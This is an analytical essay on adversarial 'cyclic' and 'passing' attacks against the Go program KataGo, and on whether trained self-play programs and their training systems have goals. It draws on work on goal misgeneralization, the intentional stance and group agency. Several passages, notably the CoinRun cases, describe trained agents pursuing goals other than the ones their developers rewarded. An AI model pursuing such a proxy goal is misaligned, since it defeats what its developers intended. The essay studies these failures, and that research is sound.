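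The nine rounds increased the computation an attacker needs the most, at least for attacks that work against extensive search. Over those rounds, training the defenders took 282 processor-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Learning to stop a known attack therefore takes comparatively little computation. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, and for training methods that generalise better from known ones.

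The 467% figure for the transformer is misleading because it includes the 2,223 processor-days already spent training the original attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took 409 more, compared with the 563 spent training the transformer. Switching to a transformer therefore provided little protection against someone who already had an attacker for KataGo.

### Where KataGo stands now

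In the Go Magic interview, which the host places a year or two after the attack research, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because no one knows how to make neural networks reliable in such positions.

Wu attributes the problem to the number of possible combinations. The result of a fight between surrounded groups depends on how many liberties each group has, which ones they share, the size of their eyes, and whether either player can use the rules on repetition to gain time. A fight may involve three or four groups at once. Self-play covers many of these combinations for ordinary groups, but the network doesn't apply enough of that knowledge to loops. Adding examples can fix most cases but still leave a particular combination that the network misjudges.

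Wu had a similar experience on 9×9 boards, where KataGo kept changing its evaluations and refuting its own play. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* had several months of extra training on that board size, including on many positions that the main network had misjudged. It is much stronger on 9×9 than KataGo's main networks, but Wu says many lines still have questionable evaluations.

KataGo is still improving through its public training run, according to *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, the notes for a May 2026 release. It now also supports transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that transformers alone will protect it from the ring attack.

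## What goal did the trained programs acquire?

Judging by the cyclic attacks, the trained programs probably acquired the goal of winning the game. In those games KataGo plays like someone who wants to win but wrongly thinks their stones are safe. By the usual definitions this is a capability failure, because KataGo isn't competently pursuing some other goal. But behaviour alone can't completely rule out a narrower goal, such as winning only ordinary games. The passing attack also looks more like a case of a wrong goal.

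### Five candidates

The table lists five goals that a program like KataGo might have acquired and what each predicts in a cyclic attack. The predictions are inferences from the goals, since Wang and colleagues recorded how KataGo played but didn't test what it was aiming for.

| Candidate | When the attack begins | With more search | Once the danger is visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being unexploitable | Secures the ring early, in case this opponent knows how to capture it | Fewer losses | Saves the ring |
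| Winning the game | Ignores the attack if it judges the ring to be safe | Fewer losses, because its judgement improves | Saves the ring if it can |
| Winning against opponents like itself | Stops trying once weak moves show that the opponent is no copy | No clear effect | No reason to save the ring |
| Reproducing what search and past results predict | Plays whatever usually worked in positions that look similar | No change in the network's own choices | No response unless training covered similar positions |
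| No goal | Plays moves that have little to do with the result | No clear effect | No change of plan |
| *Recorded behaviour* | *Often ignores the attack, while over 99% sure of winning* | *Fewer losses* | *Usually saves the ring if its search finds out in time* |

The second candidate matches the record best. The fourth describes the network fairly well, since it names the network's two main training targets. But when the search and the network disagree, the complete program plays the move the search ranks highest.

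The third candidate fails if we take it literally. The attacker plays so poorly that it is obviously not a copy of KataGo, yet KataGo keeps building a large lead. In a looser version, KataGo's goal is to beat everyone, but it assumes they will play as it would. That assumption is a belief about the opponent, so this version belongs with the second candidate. KataGo's search does make this assumption, because it uses KataGo's own network to predict both players' moves.

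### Does more search improve its judgement?

The attacker won fewer games when KataGo searched more, but Wang and colleagues warn that this doesn't by itself show better judgement, because KataGo might build fewer rings when it searches more. They compare this to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, even if they can't tell which are poisonous.

The attacker may also do worse because it predicts a searching opponent less accurately. An earlier version of the attacker won all its games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but not when it used the usual shortcut.

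To remove these complications, a Go expert on the team chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each, the ring was already on the board and KataGo had its last chance to win. The team then gave KataGo more visits and checked which move it ranked first. An inconclusive move is typically a threat that the opponent has to answer but that doesn't solve the main problem.

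| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A dislike of rings can't explain this improvement, since KataGo had no chance to avoid them. The network stayed the same, and so did any goal it had learned. Only the amount of search changed, and KataGo mostly switched to saving its stones, as we would expect from a player with the right aim and a false belief.

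The same error can persist with far more search than this. The team gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five other positions, taken from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move every time. Attackers trained against more search also set traps that take longer to play out. In a sample of 25 games, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win when it used ten million visits, compared with 6.4 moves in games with less search.

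KataGo also resigns once it evaluates the ring as lost. In a game against the team's expert, it used 100,000 visits per move and resigned at move 210, long after his stones had surrounded the ring at move 122. The saving moves are better evidence of a program's goal than resigning, which is weak evidence because it is an optional feature. The researchers switched it off for Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

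### Why unexploitability is an odd goal for one player

A training game gives the program one result against one opponent. The program's exploitability depends on its worst result against any possible opponent, so no single game can show whether its exploitability is zero.

A single move in rock-paper-scissors can't show whether a player is unexploitable. A player who throws rock might do so every time or might be following the unexploitable strategy. Unexploitability depends on the player's whole strategy, including how they would play in games that never take place.

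In Go, the goals of winning and being unexploitable are more similar. A player who never gives up a forced win is unexploitable when playing the favoured colour, and needs no goal beyond winning. With unlimited search, a program would therefore do equally well with either goal.

The two goals can recommend different moves to a player who makes mistakes. Suppose a program has two options:

- Move A leads to a complicated position, which the program goes on to win 95% of the time against any opponent.
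- Move B wins 99% of the time against copies of the program, but always loses to one strange reply that the copies never play.

A program whose goal is to be unexploitable should choose A, because A's worst case is 95%, compared with 0% for B. Self-play rewards B because the strange reply never comes up. A program whose goal is to win every game can still choose B, because it has never met the opponent that would make B a mistake.

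KataGo shows no sign of the caution that the first goal would require. A cautious program could still form rings. In the same game against the expert, closing the ring was the best move at that point, and KataGo's mistake was not defending the ring afterwards.

Unexploitability is therefore easier to understand as a standard researchers apply to a finished strategy, or possibly as an aim of training, than as a goal a player pursues during a game.

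### Goal misgeneralization or capability failure?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a trained program can fail in a new situation. In a *capability failure*, it no longer does anything sensible. In *goal misgeneralization*, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded.

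Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the program received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the program skilfully made its way to the right-hand end and often missed the coin, because it had learned to go right.

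*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that showed both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the program showed goal misgeneralization by following the partner just as skilfully, and it kept losing points.

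For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues require two things in the new situation:

- The program has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal but does fit another one.

Both papers appeared before the Go attacks, so applying their definitions to KataGo is an inference. Langosco and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns a reward. In a cyclic attack, KataGo wrongly predicts what will happen to its stones but correctly treats losing them as bad, which points to a capability failure.

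The first condition in Shah and colleagues' definition is harder to apply. They provisionally call a model capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with learning from scratch. By this standard, KataGo was capable of beating any particular cyclic attacker. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, each defender soon learned to beat the attacker it trained with, and training all nine defenders took less than 2% of the computation used to train KataGo. But new attackers kept succeeding, so KataGo was not capable of beating cyclic attackers in general. Whether it meets the condition therefore depends on how broadly we define the new situation.

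The answer is clearer for the second condition. The CoinRun program reliably reached the end of the level, but it is hard to name anything comparable that KataGo reliably achieves in the games it loses. It loses the ring and the lead it has built up. It keeps its value estimate high for most of the game, but any program that picks moves by its value estimate will tend to do that. If we counted this as KataGo's goal, almost every mistaken prediction would be a case of goal misgeneralization.

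"Capability failure" is therefore the better label, although it isn't a perfect fit. Shah and colleagues have in mind programs that break down or act randomly, whereas KataGo goes wrong in one kind of position and still plays strongly on the rest of the board.

The effects of retraining also point this way. In CoinRun, moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the program much better at going for the coin. In the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a cyclic attacker, but slightly different rings still defeated it. If KataGo had only had the wrong goal, we might expect a correction to carry over from one ring to the next. Tseng and colleagues instead conclude that Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. The comparison with CoinRun is only suggestive, because CoinRun is far simpler and the CoinRun researchers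 didn't train an opponent to look for remaining weaknesses.

### The passing attack is different

In the passing attack, KataGo played without search and passed while the attacker's scattered stones were still on the board. It misjudged who would win under the scoring rule, rather than overlooking a capture.

In the 250 games the researchers sampled, KataGo's last value estimate was always above 99.5%. Its predictions of the final score were typically off by 223 points (a mean squared error of 49,742). The attacker's much smaller network was typically off by about 1.8 points on its second-to-last move (a mean squared error of 3.18). A network can therefore learn to predict these results, and Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because the games were so unlike its self-play games.

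This case comes closer to meeting both conditions for goal misgeneralization. The task was well within a network's abilities, and KataGo's behaviour fits another recognisable goal, winning as people would score the game. It was far ahead by that standard, so passing was reasonable. By Langosco and colleagues' rule of thumb, a mistake about scoring counts as a goal error because it is a mistake about what earns a reward.

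This verdict depends on the scoring rule. If the intended goal was to win under human conventions, KataGo achieved it and there was no failure to explain. If it was to win under the computer rules in force, KataGo either had a different goal or had the right goal and misjudged the score.

Search helps decide between these two explanations. A search that looks two passes ahead reaches the end of the game, where it uses the result under the rules instead of the network's estimate. The attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits. The complete program therefore seems to aim at winning under the official rules, even though its network alone plays as if another rule applied.

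### A false belief or a narrower goal?

An important objection to calling KataGo's problem a false belief is that we can't observe beliefs and goals separately. We infer both from the same moves, so we can often explain those moves with a different goal if we also assume a different belief.

Suppose KataGo plays elsewhere when it could have saved its ring. Here are two explanations:

- It wants to win and wrongly believes that the ring is safe.
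- It knows that the ring is in danger but only wants to win ordinary games, in which large rings don't matter.

Different combinations of goal and belief can predict the same move. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) shows why this problem is so general. It treats a system as if it were trying to maximise the probability that some goal event will occur. That probability depends on both the event and the system's beliefs, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

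KataGo's value estimate doesn't settle what goal the program acquired, because it functions as both a belief and a desire. It predicts the chance of winning, so when it stays above 99%, it looks like a false belief. But KataGo's search also uses it to choose moves, which is the role of a desire. In the middle of a game, no separate part of the program distinguishes "this position will probably win" from "this position is good". The two can be distinguished only when the search reaches a finished game.

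The experiment with ten positions is a better test because it changed what KataGo could predict without changing the network. If saving rings were not part of KataGo's goal, predicting that a ring was about to die should have made no difference to its play. But it usually saved the ring, which is evidence against the simplest version of the narrower goal.

A more complicated goal can still fit the evidence. For example, KataGo's goal might be to win only in positions where a search of the current size finds the danger. But this goal has to change whenever someone changes the number of visits in the search, whereas the explanation that KataGo has the goal of winning but misjudges loops stays the same. Whether that advantage is decisive depends on what we think it means for a program to have a goal.

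### Dennett's chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses this question using the example of a chess-playing computer. We could predict its moves from its physical parts or from the design of its program, but an opponent usually does better by treating it as a player who wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett calls this third approach the *intentional stance*.

Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that the test for treating a system as having beliefs and desires is whether doing so is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour successfully. Good chess computers pass this test, but whether they "really" have beliefs and desires is a separate question. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views on that question. Realists think having a belief is an objective fact about what is going on inside, like being infected with a virus, while interpretationists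 think it is more like having style or talent.

The cyclic attack allows us to compare several ways of predicting KataGo, although Wang and colleagues don't describe it in these terms:

- An ordinary search assumes that KataGo will find a good reply, so it would reject the trap.
- The attacker's search runs KataGo's network to see what it will play. This works very well and doesn't require any assumption about KataGo's goals.
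- The human expert didn't have access to the network's predictions during his games. He could rely on KataGo to play well in general but to overlook the danger to a large ring.

The expert's approach is close to taking the intentional stance and attributing a false belief to the program, and it worked against several top programs. The description "wants to win, but misjudges loops" therefore passes Dennett's test. The description "wants to win only ordinary games" would have served him almost as well, at least until the program detected the danger. An interpretationist might say there is no further fact about which description is right, while a realist would look inside the network for a difference between them.

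### Measuring goals from behaviour

Two groups have turned Dennett's idea into mathematics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. An *agent* explanation specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually chooses the best action for it. A *device* explanation lists which output follows which input. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

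G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent explanations give to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device explanations give to it. If the agent explanations make the behaviour four times as likely, the answer is 80%.

This method can give simple explanations more weight at the start. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heating when it is cold" is about as simple as "keep the room at the right temperature". Orseau and colleagues note, however, that a mechanical description of AlphaGo's move-choosing network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. This is true even when the network plays without search.

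However, they only tested the method on a shape moving through a small grid with four possible targets, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out. The method would be hard to apply to a cyclic attack, because KataGo is so far ahead for most of the game that almost any move keeps the win. Suppose 199 of 200 legal moves keep it. If only the result counts, an agent explanation gives each of these moves nearly the same probability as a random player would. Most of KataGo's moves would then give almost no evidence about whether its goal is to win.

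Langosco and colleagues use the same method in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. A program meets the definition if it gets low reward in the new situation and its behavior is better explained by treating it as an agent than as a device. Taken literally, this could include a program that has the intended goal but fails because of a false belief. Their informal definition excludes such a program because it requires a goal other than the intended one.

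MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a supposed goal helps to predict a system's choices. They build models that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence, choose the one that predicts best, and compare it with random guessing. The score is the average of

log p − log(1/n)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual choice, and n is the number of options.

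In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts this with the right frequency, and the score is

0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the highest possible score, 0.69. So does a mouse that always goes away from it, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. The researchers mention that one could give the second mouse a negative score instead.

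This matters for KataGo in the ten positions. Suppose we treat each position as a choice between winning and not winning, and count an inconclusive move as not winning. With 1,600 visits, KataGo never makes the winning choice and scores 0.69. With 500,000 visits, it makes the winning choice in eight positions and scores 0.19. By the original measure, it becomes less goal-directed as its play improves. With the negative sign, its score rises from −0.69 to 0.19.

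Neither version shows that KataGo was trying to lose when it had less search. The researchers picked these positions because KataGo had made a mistake in each, so the positions don't represent its play in general. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their measure, which depends on the situations a system happens to meet and so can give two almost identical programs very different scores.

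They suggest that one might identify a system's true goal by changing its situation and seeing which goal still predicts its behaviour. By this standard, "winning" does fairly well for KataGo. It predicts its play in ordinary games and the effect of extra search in cyclic positions, but it doesn't predict the original blunders unless we also assume the false belief.

They also found that success is weaker evidence for a goal when the goal is easy to achieve. In a small grid world, their measure of how strongly a program pursued its reward fell as they made the target area larger. By the same reasoning, KataGo's wins against strong players are much better evidence that it aims to win than are the large leads it builds against a weak attacker.

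### Goals that come from training

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system's goals depend on how it came to behave as it does, not just on its present behaviour.

Butlin first distinguishes functions from goals. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it isn't an agent and doesn't pursue a goal. An image classifier has the function of labelling images correctly. It learns from the right answer for each image, and its answers don't affect which image comes next. A program that learns to play a video game from its score is different because its moves change the situations it will face, and it learns to choose moves because they lead to higher scores later. He counts such a program as an agent, even after its training ends.

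By this account, the frozen KataGo can still have the goal of winning, and its losses are failures by its own standard. Its method of judging groups also has a function, to determine whether stones are safe, and it malfunctions on large rings. This fits well with the idea that the program has a correct goal and a false belief.

KataGo is a complicated case because its network also learns from something like right answers, mainly the search's move choices and the results of finished games. Butlin argues that a network that only copies a trained agent's moves is not itself an agent, even if it behaves identically. But KataGo's network copies its own search, which compares moves by where they lead. The network then guides the next search. Since this process selects moves for their effect on later results, KataGo probably meets Butlin's condition, though a separate network trained only to copy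 KataGo's finished games would not.

The results KataGo learned from all came from games against versions of itself, so its training history fits the goals of "winning" and "winning against opponents like itself" equally well. To tell which goal it acquired, we need evidence from games against other kinds of opponents, such as the cyclic attacks.

### Is reward the goal?

A program trained to win may not want to win. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against inferring a program's goal from what it was rewarded for. Rewards change a program by making certain behaviour more likely. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to recognise rubbish and pick it up without learning to care about the reward.

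Training also can't distinguish between things that always occur together. If a program receives a reward only for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object, training favours programs that go to red objects as much as programs that go to the target. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care more about other things.

The same argument applies to unexploitability. Even if KataGo's developers had rewarded it for being hard to exploit, it might not have acquired that goal. It might instead have learned to play cautiously, or to avoid positions in which earlier attackers had succeeded.

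In a later note, Turner limited the essay to programs that learn without a model of their environment, through methods such as PPO. KataGo has such a model, since it knows the rules of Go and uses them to look ahead. This leads to the objection that KataGo's search does aim at winning, and the network is a shortcut for that search. When the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the true result instead of the network's prediction. With unlimited time, it would examine every possible game, and the network's mistakes would no longer matter.

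A defender of Turner's argument can reply that KataGo never has unlimited time. In the middle of a game, most of the positions it examines are far from finished, so its choice of move depends mostly on its learned value estimate. That estimate may partly track something that usually accompanied winning in self-play, such as surrounding a small enemy group.

The two Go attacks suggest that each side is right about a different part of the game. In the passing attack, the end of the game was two moves away, and 32 visits were enough to correct the network, whereas in some cyclic positions a billion visits failed to do so. The actual rules therefore strongly influence KataGo's choices near the end of a game, while earlier it depends mainly on what its network learned from self-play.

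## Does the goal belong to one player or to the whole training system?

Winning is a goal of the individual player. Being unexploitable is more plausibly a goal of the whole training system, but only if the system finds and corrects its players' weaknesses. Plain self-play doesn't do this reliably, so when it approaches an equilibrium, the equilibrium is better described as a by-product of competition or as the designers' purpose. The goal is more plausibly attributed to a league with exploiters, because the league corrects some weaknesses. The criteria for agency behind these judgments come from work on companies, courts and AI systems in general, so applying them to self-play is an inference.

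| | Finished player | Pair in self-play | League with exploiters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What training rewards | Nothing any more | Each side for beating the other | Each program for beating the opponents it meets |
| What looks for weaknesses | Nothing | Each side, but only in the other's current play | Exploiters |
| What happens to a weakness | It stays | It may disappear, come and go, or stay | Main agents train against any exploiter that finds it |

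### What could two opponents be aiming at together?

One side's gain is the other's loss, so a pair of players can't get better at winning as a pair. If the pair has a goal of its own, it must involve something else that can improve. The natural candidate is the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses:

g(σ, τ) = v(b(τ), τ) − v(σ, b(σ))

The first term is the most the first player could earn against τ, and the second is the least σ could earn. The gap is zero when σ and τ form an equilibrium and positive otherwise.

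A player can start winning without narrowing the gap. If both players always throw rock, the gap is 2, because each player could gain a point by switching to paper. If the first player switches, they win every round, but the gap is still 2, because the second player could now go from losing a point to winning one by throwing scissors.

Each player would benefit from an opponent that stayed exploitable, so neither has a reason to close the gap for its own sake. Equilibrium would therefore be a goal of the pair, but not of either player.

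AlphaZero and KataGo usually use the same network for both sides, which makes the pair look more like a single player. Training still doesn't aim for unexploitable play. It adjusts the network towards moves that help whichever side is playing them, and no step measures how far the network's play is from unexploitable.

### Can a group have a goal that none of its members has?

Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea that groups can be agents in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that they give three conditions for agency, which are necessary and jointly sufficient. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as follows:

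- The system has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

A group can meet these conditions with attitudes that its members don't share. Suppose three directors agree that their company should invest in a project if and only if it is legal, affordable and popular. Each director doubts a different one of these, so all three oppose investing. But each requirement has the support of the other two directors, so if the board votes on the requirements separately and follows the results, the company invests.

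The conflict between two self-play opponents doesn't rule out a shared goal either. List accepts that members of a group agent may have deep and lasting disagreements about what the group should do.

However, people can produce a joint effect without forming a group agent. List says that when workers strike or villagers provide something together, the individuals may still be the only agents. He considers group agency real where we need it to explain what the group does. Economists, for example, explain a firm's behaviour by treating the firm as an agent that maximises profit.

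Plain self-play seems to fail this test. We can explain its behaviour by the fact that training rewards each side for beating the other. Adding that the pair has a shared goal of reaching an equilibrium explains nothing further, and it wrongly predicts that the players will settle down in cases where they keep cycling through the same strategies.

### The case for the whole

In some games, improvement makes sense only for a population. Balduzzi and colleagues call the performance of an individual player meaningless in a purely cyclic game, where beating one opponent means losing to another. They instead compare two populations, P and Q, by the quantity

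v(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ Aᵢⱼ qⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the result of player i from P against player j from Q, and p and q are the mixtures that the two populations use at equilibrium. Adding a player to a population never lowers the population's score against any other, so a population can improve steadily even when its members beat one another in a circle. In a transitive game, the formula compares only the best player from each population, so the population's goal is the same as its best player's.

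This shows that a population can have a sensible objective when a single player doesn't, but not that the objective is to be unexploitable. Balduzzi and colleagues aim more broadly for the population to discover and master each of a game's strategic components.

PSRO is a better example of a system that aims at equilibrium, because it calculates one in every round. It arguably meets all three of List's conditions. Its table of results represents how its players do against one another, and it acts by training a new player. In the double oracle method, on which PSRO is based, the goal appears in the stopping rule, which is to continue until a best response gains nothing. A thermostat works in a similar way, comparing the temperature with a setting and acting on the difference.

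The resemblance is weaker in practice. The version of PSRO that Balduzzi and colleagues describe runs for a fixed number of rounds instead of using such a stopping rule. It also calculates an equilibrium among only the players it already has, which may be far from an equilibrium of the full game.

The AlphaStar league gives another reason to assign the goal to the whole training system, because its programs have different jobs. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by exposing the player's flaws, rather than by trying to become good against everyone. It calls this the key insight of the league, and concludes that it isn't enough for every program to play to win. On this description, making the main agents robust is a task for the league as a whole.

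### A by-product, or the designers' purpose?

If self-play approaches an equilibrium, it may do so with each side only trying to win. Prices in a competitive market work the same way. They often settle near the level where buyers want as much as sellers offer, though no buyer or seller has to aim for this. A seller with unsold goods cuts the price to make a sale, and a buyer who can't find goods offers more.

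An equilibrium can also be the designers' purpose without being a goal of the system they build. For example, if researchers replace the equilibrium calculation in PSRO, as Lanctot and colleagues designed it, with equal weights, the players train in exactly the same way against a different mixture. The aim of reaching an equilibrium was in that calculation, and no player had it.

DeepMind describes the league's exploiters as helping the main agents, but training rewards an exploiter for beating its opponents, whether or not those opponents learn from losing. Vinyals and colleagues calculated equilibria over the league's players, but used them to analyse the training run, not to choose opponents.

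During training, AlphaStar's value estimate used information from both the player's and the opponent's perspectives. In a test against fixed opponents, programs trained this way won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for programs trained without the opponent's information. The value estimate arguably belonged to the pair more than to either player, but it predicted who would win, not how much either player could gain by changing strategy.

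A training system may still have a goal. Companies also get their goals from founders and managers, and List still counts them as agents. He argues that a sufficiently autonomous AI system is a new agent however people created it, just as adults are distinct from the parents who raised them. So we have to consider both what the designers intended and what the system does when its players become exploitable.

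### Does training correct departures from unexploitable play?

A simple behavioural test is to push a system away from a supposed goal and see whether it returns. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) quotes a similar idea from Flint, who defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states.

Two learners playing matching pennies with the hedging rule fail the test. If both start at the equilibrium, choosing heads half the time, and we push one of them to 80%, the gap g rises from 0 to 0.6. In the continuous-time version described earlier, the players then circle the equilibrium forever, and the gap swings between 0.6 and about 0.89.

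Fictitious play meets the goal in one sense, because the average strategy over the whole run becomes less exploitable. Suppose two copies play rock-paper-scissors, and we force both to throw rock for the first 100 rounds. Their average strategy then has an exploitability of 1. Once they are free to choose, that exploitability falls to 100/t after t rounds in total, which is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The latest strategy doesn't improve in this way, so the finished player benefits only if the developers release the average.

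The double oracle method also reaches unexploitable play in finite two-player zero-sum games if its best responses are exact, although exploitability can rise along the way.

The AlphaStar league partly meets the goal of unexploitable play, because it can correct only the weaknesses that its exploiters find. DeepMind quotes Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, as saying he could still spot some of the finished system's weaknesses.

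KataGo's self-play did not correct its weakness to the cyclic attack by itself. It needed positions that Wu, KataGo's developer, added. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that some of these came from discoveries by Go players online. The system that made the correction therefore included Wu, the researchers who found the attack and the online players, as well as the training program.

Developers could automate more of this by training attackers continuously alongside KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training against attacks could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing power. The later experiment with nine rounds of attack and defence was a step in this direction, but a new attacker still beat the final defender.

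Passing the test isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, and a market price may return to its earlier level after a shock. We also need to know why the system returns.

### Would training respond if exploitability changed?

Kenton and colleagues propose a stricter test. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

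Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Now suppose the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. Going right then succeeds 30% of the time, and going left 70%. If the mouse can learn about the change and switches to going left, it is an agent by this definition.

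The method also distinguishes goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that only wants cheese will stop adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

We can apply the same idea to self-play by changing a program's exploitability without changing the results of its training games. In the earlier game, the first player goes left, right or straight ahead. Suppose going straight ahead always loses, and the first player has stopped trying it. We then change the rules so that going straight ahead wins unless the second player makes one particular reply, which it hasn't learned.

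The second player was unexploitable before the change but now loses every game to an opponent who goes straight ahead. If neither side tries this move in training, though, their games and strategies stay the same. Self-play would respond if we changed who wins the games it actually plays. By this test, plain self-play aims to win training games, not to be unexploitable.

If one of a league's exploiters tries going straight ahead, the main agents lose to it and learn the reply. The exploiter responds only to its own wins, so it would keep exploiting the main agents in the same way if they stopped learning from their losses. If anything has the goal of making the main agents hard to exploit, it is the league as a whole.

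Kenton and colleagues give an example of a whole with a goal that its parts lack. In a common training method, a *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* picks the action with the highest estimate. The two can be described in detail as separate agents, with the critic aiming for accurate estimates and the actor for a high estimate, or more coarsely as one agent that aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues say that both descriptions are accurate, and that whether we find an agent can depend on how much detail we include.

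So we can't reject a league's goal just because no member has it. By that reasoning, we might have to reject the goals of individual players too. Langosco and colleagues found conflicting aims inside their CoinRun program, which also had an actor and a critic. During training, the coin had always been next to the wall at the end of the level. They then let the character walk through that wall. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going in all 114 cases where the character reached it.

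The causal test is less helpful for deciding whether two opponents form one agent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure groups decisions that respond to the same goal variable, so they acknowledge that it wrongly merges a human and a robot who share a goal. It would apparently also merge the two opponents in self-play if we described the result of the game with one variable, but not if we gave each player a separate score.

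Langosco and colleagues likewise say that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. One likely reason is that their definition describes goals as rewards for individual steps, each consisting of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The gap g depends on complete strategies, so no step in a single game determines it. We could treat the whole training run as one long game, with the networks' current settings as the situation. The gap could then be a reward, but nobody could calculate it for full-size Go.

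### What remains when training stops?

By the causal test, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but usually not the frozen program it produces. They compare the program to a thermostat. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

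This conflicts with Butlin's account, on which a program trained to pursue a goal keeps that goal after training. List's comparison with parents and children also suggests that a finished player can be an agent in its own right. The disagreement is partly about what we want to explain by calling something an agent. Butlin's account concerns how the program's behaviour came about, while the causal test checks whether that behaviour would still change.

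KataGo falls between these cases because it still searches after training and takes the current rules into account. If we told it that the komi had changed, it could choose different moves. Because it can adapt to some changes in how to win, it supports the view that the frozen player has that goal. But it doesn't adapt its predictions to a new kind of opponent.

A finished player can also be unexploitable without having that as its goal. Cepheus is almost unexploitable, although it plays poker from a stored strategy and doesn't monitor its own weaknesses. If training ends much further from an equilibrium, a player of this kind can't correct its strategy during play.

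The single player that developers release from a successful league may not be as robust as the league itself. A mixture of players can be unexploitable even when each player in it is exploitable, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A frozen player also keeps any weakness that an attacker finds. Later KataGo networks learned from the cyclic attack, but the one Wang and colleagues attacked in 2022 is still as easy to beat as it was then.
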